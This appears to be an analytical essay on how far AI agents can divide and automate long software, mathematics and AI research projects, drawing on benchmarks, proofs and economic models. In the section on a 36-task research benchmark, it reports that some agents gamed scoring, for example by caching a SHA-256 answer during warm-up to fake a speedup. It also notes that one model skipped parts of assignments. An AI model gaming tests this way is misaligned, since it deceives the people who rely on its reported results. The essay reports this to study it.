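Better models explain part of the success. Carlini had given the same compiler project to earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 was the first to write one that could compile the Linux kernel. Similarly, scores on MirrorCode nearly doubled in a year, even though one agent in a simple scaffold wrote each program.

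Some of this improvement probably comes from training on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Vetto points out that rebuilding a program suits this method because hundreds of automatic tests can reward partial progress. Developers can create more such tasks from existing open-source programs, but they can't easily score a model on whether it chose a good research question.

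But training alone doesn't seem to explain why agents do so much better on easy-to-check tasks. If it were the main explanation, agents should do almost as well on tasks where developers can score the result during training but agents can't easily test their own work. Greenblatt's impression is that agents do much worse on these tasks, and that the further drop to tasks developers can't easily score either is smaller. This suggests that being able to test and repair their work as they go helps agents more than having trained on work that can be scored. This is one researcher's impression, though, and he didn't measure the two effects separately.

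The evidence for splitting up projects is more mixed. Cursor's single agent failed where an organised group succeeded, and Greenblatt found that basic scaffolds weren't enough for very large projects. He thinks the scaffold matters most once a task would fill at least a third of the text a model can process at once. But MirrorCode and ProgramBench show that a single agent can rebuild substantial programs if it has enough time and can test its work.

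Carlini compared different models but not different team sizes, so it is unclear whether one agent could have written the compiler more slowly for the same $20,000. The result supports Cotra's argument either way, because each session lasted only a small part of the project and new sessions could continue from the work that earlier ones had left. It is much weaker evidence that agents can divide up a project without tests, since even with excellent tests the agents needed Carlini to split up the kernel.

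## A mathematical proof found by ten thousand agents

A team can list many of the parts of a software project in advance, but solving a hard mathematical problem may require an idea nobody has had yet. Cotra therefore gave a mathematician's year of struggling with a conjecture as a possible exception to the argument that long projects can be split up. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

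### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p = \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out the motion. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

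In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether the equations of fluid motion allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at a blowup.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blowup can happen. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into an ever thinner thread as it spins faster.

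The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit and calculate the force it would need, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that blowup never happens, while C and D require an example in which it does. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D.

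### How OpenAI organised the search

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They had a powerful new model in training, so they set it to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

The researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups, so nobody had to guess whether blowup was possible. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and assigned some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup that occurs with no outside force acting on the fluid.

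This convinced the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other problems to this one and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received insights in this way. The researchers also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

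If the Euler agents started with the others, their work took up the first 50 of the 88 hours. The agents that built on it then needed at most about 38 hours.

| | All problems | Navier–Stokes only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 4.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Tokens written | 300 billion | 130 billion |
| Cost at the public price of GPT-6 Astra | $15 million | $6.5 million |

The costs are based on Willison's estimate for the whole effort. OpenAI put its own cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

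On average, each of the 10,000 agents wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. By Brooks's formula, a group that size has about 50 million pairs of agents that could communicate, nearly 20 times the number of messages. Unless most messages went to many agents at once, the great majority of pairs never communicated directly.

People made the largest decisions, as Carlini did for the compiler. They chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes and arranged for the groups to share their insights. But some of these decisions look easy to automate. Deciding to try all four versions takes no mathematical insight, and a manager agent could move workers towards whatever had just succeeded. Choosing which unfinished ideas to pass on is harder, though Codex did at least part of that.

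OpenAI has said much less about how agents within a group divided the work. The agents clearly tried different approaches in parallel, but it is less clear whether they split the successful approach into pieces or a few agents did most of the important reasoning.

### How the proof fits together

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, rewrote the proof for human readers in two parts. The first part, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), runs to about 180 pages and constructs a vortex that nearly satisfies the equations except in a ring-shaped region around its axis, where the error is large. The second part adds rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels that error. Each round of corrections leaves a remainder for the next round to correct, and the final remainder is smooth enough to serve as the outside force.

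A mistake anywhere in this chain could invalidate the result. GPT-6 Astra therefore translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The translation and checking took 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. That is far less work than checking the whole proof.

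Lean catches logical errors almost as well as the perfect checker in the earlier calculation for chained pieces, so an agent's failed attempts at a step take time but don't make the rest of the chain less reliable.

Proved results are also easy to hand over, because an agent can use a lemma, a smaller result within a proof, without knowing how another agent found it. Nobody has to understand the complete proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in an enormous Lean file. Mathematicians were still trying to work out the proof's strategy when Tao (2026) wrote *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

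The Navier–Stokes proof also contains an idea that makes it easier to divide. The vortex has several zones, from its core to the fluid outside, and a change in one zone can disturb the others. These effects pass through five totals of quantities such as the flow along the axis. OpenAI's construction corrects all five totals after a change while holding the pressure on the axis fixed, so the change stays local. The totals work much like the interfaces between parts of a program.

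*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) keeps this idea but replaces several stages of the original construction with simpler ones. It also keeps OpenAI's conditions for cancelling the vortex's error with two families of pulses. So the agents seem to have contributed a way of splitting the problem, whereas MAKER's researchers had to supply one for the Towers of Hanoi.

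### Where the method came from

The broad strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had spent several years developing a way to build a blowup from infinitely many layers. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). One starts with a flow that needs only a smooth force and adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which makes the flow more extreme near the final moment but barely changes the force. Repeating this with ever finer corrections produces a blowup in the limit.

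By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the method on a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth. OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy and cites their work, according to the European Mathematical Society (2026). The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that extending recent progress to Navier–Stokes looked "very feasible" in the near future.

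That progress came from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. On 15 August, after most of a year of slow work with AI models, they found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about them.

Buckmaster questioned whether their work had helped OpenAI's model. He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and almost nobody else he knew of was trying to use smooth forces. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions and got no answer. He also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

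OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. Live Science reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, also said the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

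Even by OpenAI's account, the agents started from a promising published strategy. If Buckmaster's drafts influenced the model, they may also have helped with the missing step, which was to make the force smooth. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a very difficult research programme, but weaker evidence that they can invent one.

The Euler proof is better evidence of originality. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said the agents used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The result also differs because the agents' blowup needs no outside force. Fewer than 100 agents found the proof in about two days, so the clearest evidence of new ideas did not come from the largest group.

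In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge then proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. They also relied heavily on AI. Tao writes that they followed one of the expected paths, which was to construct an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one exists nearby.

### A quantum conjecture proved on the third day

The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns how much of a random string of bits an ordinary computer must read to predict a quantum computer's answer to a yes-or-no question about the string.

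After a quantum computer has looked at the string *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture concerns the influence of each bit, which is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

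Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The first two bits each have an influence of 0.02, and the third has 0.01. According to the conjecture, if the value varies noticeably, some bit must have a substantial influence, even if there are billions of bits. If this is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the others hardly matter. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer on most random strings without needing exponentially more looks than the quantum computer.

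PSI's research system, which ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. The proof passed Lean's checks, and the system later improved the result twice. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much of the success came from PSI's system and how much from the model. PSI has also said little about how the instances shared the work, so this case shows less about splitting up projects than OpenAI's does.

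The two cases owe a similar amount to earlier research. PSI's proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, and four specialists had proved a special case in August. The specialists told PSI that the full proof brings everything together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thought people would very likely have found a proof themselves in some more years. AI models may be especially good at combining known ideas in new ways, since they have been trained on far more of the literature than any one mathematician has read.

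### Dividing the search for an idea

A problem can be hard to split into pieces and still be easy to search in parallel. A mathematician may spend much of a year on approaches that fail, and different agents can try these at the same time. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the crucial idea, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. Each attempt still has to be long enough to reach the idea, so the agents still need to be capable.

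It is unclear how much the large group helped. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours adds up to 100 years of agent time, and OpenAI didn't report testing fewer agents with the same total budget. The new model might have found a proof with far less computation. Sharing insights may also have mattered more than the number of attempts, as it did in the smaller experiments with teams.

OpenAI's agents worked on all the open prize problems and a few others, and used more than half of their tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The announcement reported solutions only to Navier–Stokes and Euler. OpenAI moved the agents off the other problems after a short time, so the lack of reported solutions doesn't show that the agents couldn't have solved them. But a company can't estimate how often such a search will work from two successes on famous problems.

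A parallel search also needs a way to recognise the right idea. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful in the final proof. OpenAI's researchers and Codex had to select insights before anyone knew which would lead to a solution. Once an agent had a complete proof, Lean could confirm whether it was correct.

Most ideas in AI research are never settled as clearly as a mathematical proof. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose a change to a training method, only one change is a real improvement, and small experiments wrongly favour 1% of the others. The company then has about 100 false leads and at most one real improvement, and it needs larger experiments to tell them apart. Those experiments use chips that the company also needs for running agents and training its next model.

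## An AI research project taken apart

Much of the work around AI experiments is programming, which agents already do well. For example, a researcher at an AI company might think of a way for a model to search a long document for relevant words using less computation. Somebody has to program and test the idea, then judge whether the gain will hold in a much larger model.

Cotra's argument covers this project only if agents can split it up and check the pieces. Some parts meet both conditions, but several of the most important don't.

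### Which parts agents can check

In a Redwood Research post in early 2026, Greenblatt went through the parts of AI research and asked which are cheap to check and need no new ideas. He concluded that little of AI companies' current work clearly meets both conditions. Most experiments are expensive to evaluate or take judgment to think of, set up or interpret.

The table combines his view of what agents can check with how easily each kind of work divides.

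| Part of the research | Does it split? | Can agents check it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast code for a precisely specified experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Well-specified internal tools | Yes | Yes |
| Small experiments with a good benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Training environments | Yes | Uncertain |
| Collecting and preparing data | Yes | Uncertain |
| Large training runs | Hardly | No |
| Choosing ideas | Partly, since agents can explore different ones | No |
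| Interpreting ambiguous results | Hardly | No |

In the document-search project, the task best suited to an agent is writing the fast version of the code. The researcher can supply a slow version known to be correct, and the agent can revise the fast one until their outputs match on small inputs. Greenblatt thinks this could make it practical to use complicated model designs that would otherwise be too much trouble to program. Small experiments also suit an agent when a benchmark that takes little compute measures what the researchers care about, as it may when they try different instructions or scaffolds for an existing model.

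Speedups to a full-scale training run are harder to check, because showing that one works takes an expensive run. Some also change the model slightly. For example, chips that don't wait for each other waste less time but may work from slightly outdated versions of the model, and only an expensive experiment can show how much that matters.

Training environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. The work of building them can be split almost perfectly, since a thousand agents could each build a different one. But it isn't easy to tell whether an environment rewards the right behaviour, and Greenblatt doesn't know how much harm it would do if a fairly large share of them were badly flawed. Agents can also split up data work by dividing millions of documents among themselves, but they may not see the effect on a model until after training.

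Researchers sorted the work in much the same way before agents could do it well. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They thought that writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than choosing a research direction and analysing results. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity.

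Owen's interviewees were less sure about making existing code more efficient, which Greenblatt counts as easy to check if the specification is precise. The interviewees may also have been too optimistic about monitoring. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who monitor large training runs rely on rules of thumb and on-the-spot decisions, and that there is little data on how well AI can help.

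Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as in running existing models more efficiently and getting better performance out of them. They expect less help with new model architectures, which are expensive to test.

Greenblatt isn't very confident in his sorting. Companies might find ways to turn more of their research into easy-to-check tasks. Agents vastly better than people at such tasks might make large discoveries through small experiments alone, even if progress doesn't usually happen that way now. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few new ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up a lot. After moderate improvements, agents might be like those engineers. People would still supply ideas and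 some of the judgment, while agents did potentially months of work on their own.

### Greenblatt's research runs

Greenblatt also gave his agents a hard AI research task, using the same setup as for his two large software projects. The result was easy to check, but the agents had to improve something that people had already optimised well. He tentatively estimates that they made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week.

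The research task was as easy to check as the software projects, on which the agents had done months of useful work, but the agents achieved much less on it. This suggests that being easy to check isn't enough when progress depends on finding good ideas. However, this was only one task, and the easiest improvements had already been made.

The agents were poor at thinking of promising ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. They also wasted computing power and a lot of time waiting for runs to finish. Greenblatt thought better instructions could easily fix some of this waste. Splitting the task among more agents would have produced more small adjustments, but not necessarily a better idea.

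His agents did somewhat better on small AI safety projects. On relatively straightforward ones, they completed chunks of work that might take a person without AI help between a day and a few weeks. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of an assignment. Better instructions and a better scaffold mostly fixed this, and the main remaining obstacle was poor judgment. The agents made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't.

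Greenblatt often made up for this by having the agents do the project much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. This is reasonable when labour is cheap. An agent that can't tell which of 20 quick analyses matters can do all 20, but it can't do all of 20 training runs that each occupy thousands of chips. Greenblatt expected that agents would soon be able to automate many weeks of fairly well-specified safety research, and presumed the same of other AI research without compute-heavy experiments.

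### Thirty-six research tasks with a score

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a wider range of research tasks. The 36 tasks included developing small models, speeding up software, solving computational puzzles and writing fast code for Nvidia's chips. Each task began with a working but deliberately poor solution. An agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve it, and a program scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting point and an expert's solution. The researchers ran every model three times on each task, for a total of 756 runs and about $100,000 in model costs.

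Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, which was 0.237 above the lowest. The gap between the best and worst models fell to 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted only each model's best run on each task. The weaker models could often find good solutions but did so less consistently. Since a program scored every result, a company could make up for much of this difference by running a weaker model several times and keeping the best result.

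Li and colleagues also calculated three scores from the record of each run:

- Solution framing measures how quickly the agent's best score rises and how high it gets.
- Execution measures how often its changes run and give correct results, with a deduction for errors along the way.
- Feedback control measures how well it keeps its best result and recovers from changes that make things worse.

Every model scored high on execution, between 0.880 and 0.967. Scores for solution framing were much lower, between 0.473 and 0.612, and those for feedback control ranged from 0.772 to 0.928. The agents could usually carry out a change, but were worse at finding changes that led quickly to a strong solution. The framing score is only a rough measure of ideas, because an agent gets no credit for an excellent idea that it never gets to work.

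The weak points also depended on the kind of task. When developing models, agents almost always produced working changes, with an execution score of 0.985, but they scored only 0.743 on feedback control. When they wrote fast code for Nvidia's chips, framing fell to 0.370 and execution to 0.850. This is close to the work that Greenblatt considers easiest to check, so agents can struggle even with tasks that are easy to check. However, there were only four tasks of this kind.

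New ideas were rare. Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in total, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify them. They then reviewed every solution it had labelled novel and confirmed only three. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things in the picture were moving. The most common kind of solution, with 111 examples, combined several established techniques. Such combinations can still be useful, and Greenblatt's fast engineers with mediocre judgment would produce many of them.

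Another 16 solutions exploited shortcuts in the scoring. In a separate experiment, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when timing began, which raised its score without making the calculation faster. A company that relies on automatic checks would have to catch such tricks before building on the results.

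In the same study, Li and colleagues tested what an agent loses when it takes over work without any notes. Halfway through a run, they restarted the agent, erased its memory and notes, and removed all comments from the code. They then compared its next saved solution with the one the original agent produced from the same point. The original agent's solution scored 0.036 higher for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.145 higher for LongCat 2.0, but 0.013 lower for Kimi K2.7 Code.

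The best model therefore lost little from a harsher handover than most projects would require. This supports Cotra's argument, at least for tasks that take hours and where the program contains most of what a new agent needs. A research project that lasts months also produces failed ideas and doubtful results that don't appear in the code.

Lessons that an agent had written after an earlier task raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. On a task where most inputs were different, Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds trying to reuse a trick that only helps when inputs repeat. In a further test of three models, short lessons worked better than access to all the files from the earlier task. Mittal's models had done worse with summaries, but they needed exact details of unfinished work, whereas these agents needed general lessons for a new task.

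### A planner for research projects

In Li and colleagues' tests, people had already chosen each task. *Project2Task* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that starts from a broad project and writes the tasks itself. The planner first lists possible contributions, such as a method, a dataset or a way of testing a claim, and then draws a graph of which ones depend on which.

The planner considers four ways of dividing this graph:

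- separate groups of work side by side
- a chain in which each stage builds on the previous one
- parallel groups followed by a task that combines them
- a shared foundation followed by separate branches

Each layout predicts where the links in the graph should be. The planner estimates the probability *p* of a link in the places where a layout expects one, and does the same for all the other places. If *e* of *n* places have a link, the cost is

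$$-e\ln p-(n-e)\ln(1-p)$$

The planner adds the penalties for the two sets of places and chooses the layout with the lowest total. Suppose a graph has nine links among 30 possible places, and two layouts each expect links in ten of them. A layout that predicts eight of the nine links has a total penalty of about 9, compared with about 18 for one that predicts only four.

The planner then writes a contract for each task, specifying what the task must cover, what it must leave to other tasks, how to test the result and which earlier results the task needs. The brief for a project on classifying sensor data, for example, required a "lightweight" model. In the contract, the planner defined this as at least 30% fewer parameters than a standard network, and limited the work to one graphics chip.

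Xu and colleagues tried the planner on ten project briefs, which it split into roughly 30 tasks. AutoResearchClaw, an existing research agent, carried out each task and wrote a paper on it. An AI judge then scored each set of papers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coverage, overlap and consistency.

| What the research agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the overall project topic | 4.58 |
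| The planner's task titles | 5.31 |
| Full contracts, using the second-best layout | 6.48 |
| Full contracts, using the best layout | 7.15 |

Most of the gain came from the contracts, since the titles alone helped much less. So splitting a project into sensible tasks may do little good unless each worker also knows what the others are doing. But the judge compared papers, which can fit together well even if their findings are wrong. Even with full contracts, consistency scored lowest of the qualities, at 5.34.

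A second test measured the accuracy of the agent's methods on ten concrete tasks. Average accuracy rose from 0.536 to 0.759 with the planner. About four-fifths of this improvement came from three tasks on which the agent without a planner produced no valid result and so scored zero. On the other seven, average accuracy rose from 0.766 to 0.830. Accuracy fell on two of those seven, in one case from 0.747 to 0.542, possibly because the contract limited the agent's choices too much.

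The projects were also unusually easy to divide. Xu and colleagues had an AI model expand single research tasks from existing benchmarks into broader projects that had to run on modest hardware. The planner also divides each project before the experiments begin, although early results in AI research often change the plan. Xu and colleagues suggest that future versions revise the contracts in response to what happens during the work.

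### How much faster the whole project can go

Even if agents did all the easy-to-check work instantly, the project would still take as long as everything else. Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 about speeding up computers, describes this limit, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work done with AI. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

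$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

| Share of the work that agents speed up | If that share becomes 10 times faster | If it becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

By Amdahl's law, if 80% of the work becomes instant, the project can go at most five times faster, and at 95% the limit is 20 times. Some of Owen's interviewees described their work in ways that suggested agents able to handle well-defined engineering tasks could do the work that takes up half of their hours. That would at most double their speed if the rest of their work stayed the same.

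AI research also involves waiting for training runs to finish. Large runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If a company takes a year to develop a model and the final training run takes three months of that, making all the other work instant would speed up development only fourfold. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by finding training methods that need less computation. Chan, Winter and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

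The law applies to a project of fixed size, but researchers may use AI to do more work. Suppose 80% of the work becomes 100 times faster, and a team does 100 times as much of it. The team finishes no sooner, but does about 80 times as much work overall in the same period. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites this counterpoint as Gustafson's law. The value of the extra work depends on the task, as it did when Greenblatt's agents made up for poor judgment by being thorough.

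The share of research tasks that only people can do may also shrink. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this share falls steadily as AI improves. By Amdahl's law, halving it from 20% to 10% would raise the maximum speed-up from five times to ten. But the model is about AI replacing human thinking and doesn't cover shortages of chips for experiments.

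A similar limit applies to the improvements themselves. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that must run two processes, each using half of its computing power. If agents make one process ten times more efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times more efficient. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the system would only become twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI could cause spurts of progress that stall unless it also starts to improve the harder parts.

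### Can more labour replace experiments?

Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A company that suddenly had 100 times as many researchers could not give each one as much computing power as before. How much they would achieve depends on whether careful thinking can replace some of the experiments.

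Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model effective research effort *F* as a combination of research compute *K* and labour *L*:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*γ* is the weight on compute. When *σ* is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly well, and adding labour can raise research effort without limit. When *σ* is below 1, research effort can't rise above a fixed ceiling without more compute. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K<sup>γ</sup>L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>. With equal weights, this is Cotra's rule that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of compute and the square root of labour.

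Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The large shift towards compute gave an estimate of 2.58, which means compute and employees can easily replace each other.

They then counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the model, a value of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

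The table shows what different values would mean if compute stayed fixed and had the same weight as labour.

| Elasticity *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 4.6 times | 35 times | none |
| 1 (Cotra's rule) | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 0.89 (raw compute, with prices calculated differently) | 2.9 times | 7.3 times | about 300 times |
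| 0.5 (for illustration) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 (roughly the estimate for large experiments) | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The value of 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Because it is below 1, it implies a ceiling on how much research can speed up, but research could still speed up enormously before reaching it. For the next few years, the difference between 0.89 and 0.5 therefore matters more than whether *σ* is just above or just below 1. Whether it is above or below 1 matters mainly for theories in which progress accelerates without limit.

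The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. A ratio of a third is far from the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although the two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the estimates.

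Later work hasn't improved on these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive" and ask companies to publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed. They think limited compute would prevent a runaway acceleration if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models, but it isn't clear that they have to.

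Researchers can already use small models to predict some features of much larger ones. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model, but a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their conclusion. To overcome the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. More efficient algorithms alone don't help in this version, because they make large training runs more efficient too, so the ratio between small experiments and large runs stays the same.

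Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter mostly at large scale, so a company that tests everything on small models might reject some of its best ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a much larger advantage over earlier designs when there is a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of initial training improves by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of about 3 and 16.

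Choosing experiments well saves compute even when the experiments have to be large. In the earlier example, small tests left a company with one real improvement among about 100 false leads. If the company has enough compute for ten large experiments and chooses them at random, it has about a 10% chance of including the real improvement. Suppose an experienced researcher's ten picks would include it 80% of the time. To match that at random, the company would have to run 81 large experiments, so the researcher's judgment saves 71 of them.

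This kind of labour is difficult to automate by splitting up projects. A thousand agents that write code quickly don't help the company choose its ten experiments, unless some also have good research judgment. Greenblatt thinks that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts would require judgment at least as good as theirs. In early 2026 he expected this to take at least several years at the current rate of progress.

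Training agents to make these choices is also expensive, because an agent needs many practice attempts and a company can't afford a large experiment for each one. Greenblatt thinks skills learned on cheaper experiments might carry over to larger ones without much difficulty. Some practice attempts could also use experiments that cost many times as much as running the agent.

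## Tests of week-long tasks and of research judgment

Research judgment is hard to test because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good. In November 2026, METR tried to test models on it and on software tasks much longer than the ones it had used before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

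### Measuring a working week

METR needed longer tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. In May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The confidence intervals had become very wide, as figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Cotra and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* show:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
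|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

By June the old tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the limits of the best models. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities and concluded that it would have to develop more hard tasks.

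The November set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Faisal says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that now reach a working week, roughly 40 hours. At the usual ratio between the two horizons, Astra's 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours.

This is faster progress than Cotra expected in January, when 40 hours was the 80th percentile of her forecast for the end of the year. It is still well below the 100 hours or more that she had come to expect by March.

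Most of the human completion times used to calculate the new time horizons are estimates. Timing three people on one 80-hour task takes six weeks of paid work, and failed attempts don't count. Even in its previous task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

If the estimates are all too high by the same proportion, the horizons are too high but the doubling time is still right. An error that grows with the length of the task also makes the doubling time wrong. Suppose the estimates are accurate for 8-hour tasks but twice too high for 80-hour ones. If a model's measured horizon rises from 8 hours to 80 in a year, its true horizon has risen from 8 hours to 40, and the doubling time is about five months rather than the apparent 3.6.

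ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which would cause an error in the opposite direction. These professionals would finish sooner than typical ones, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

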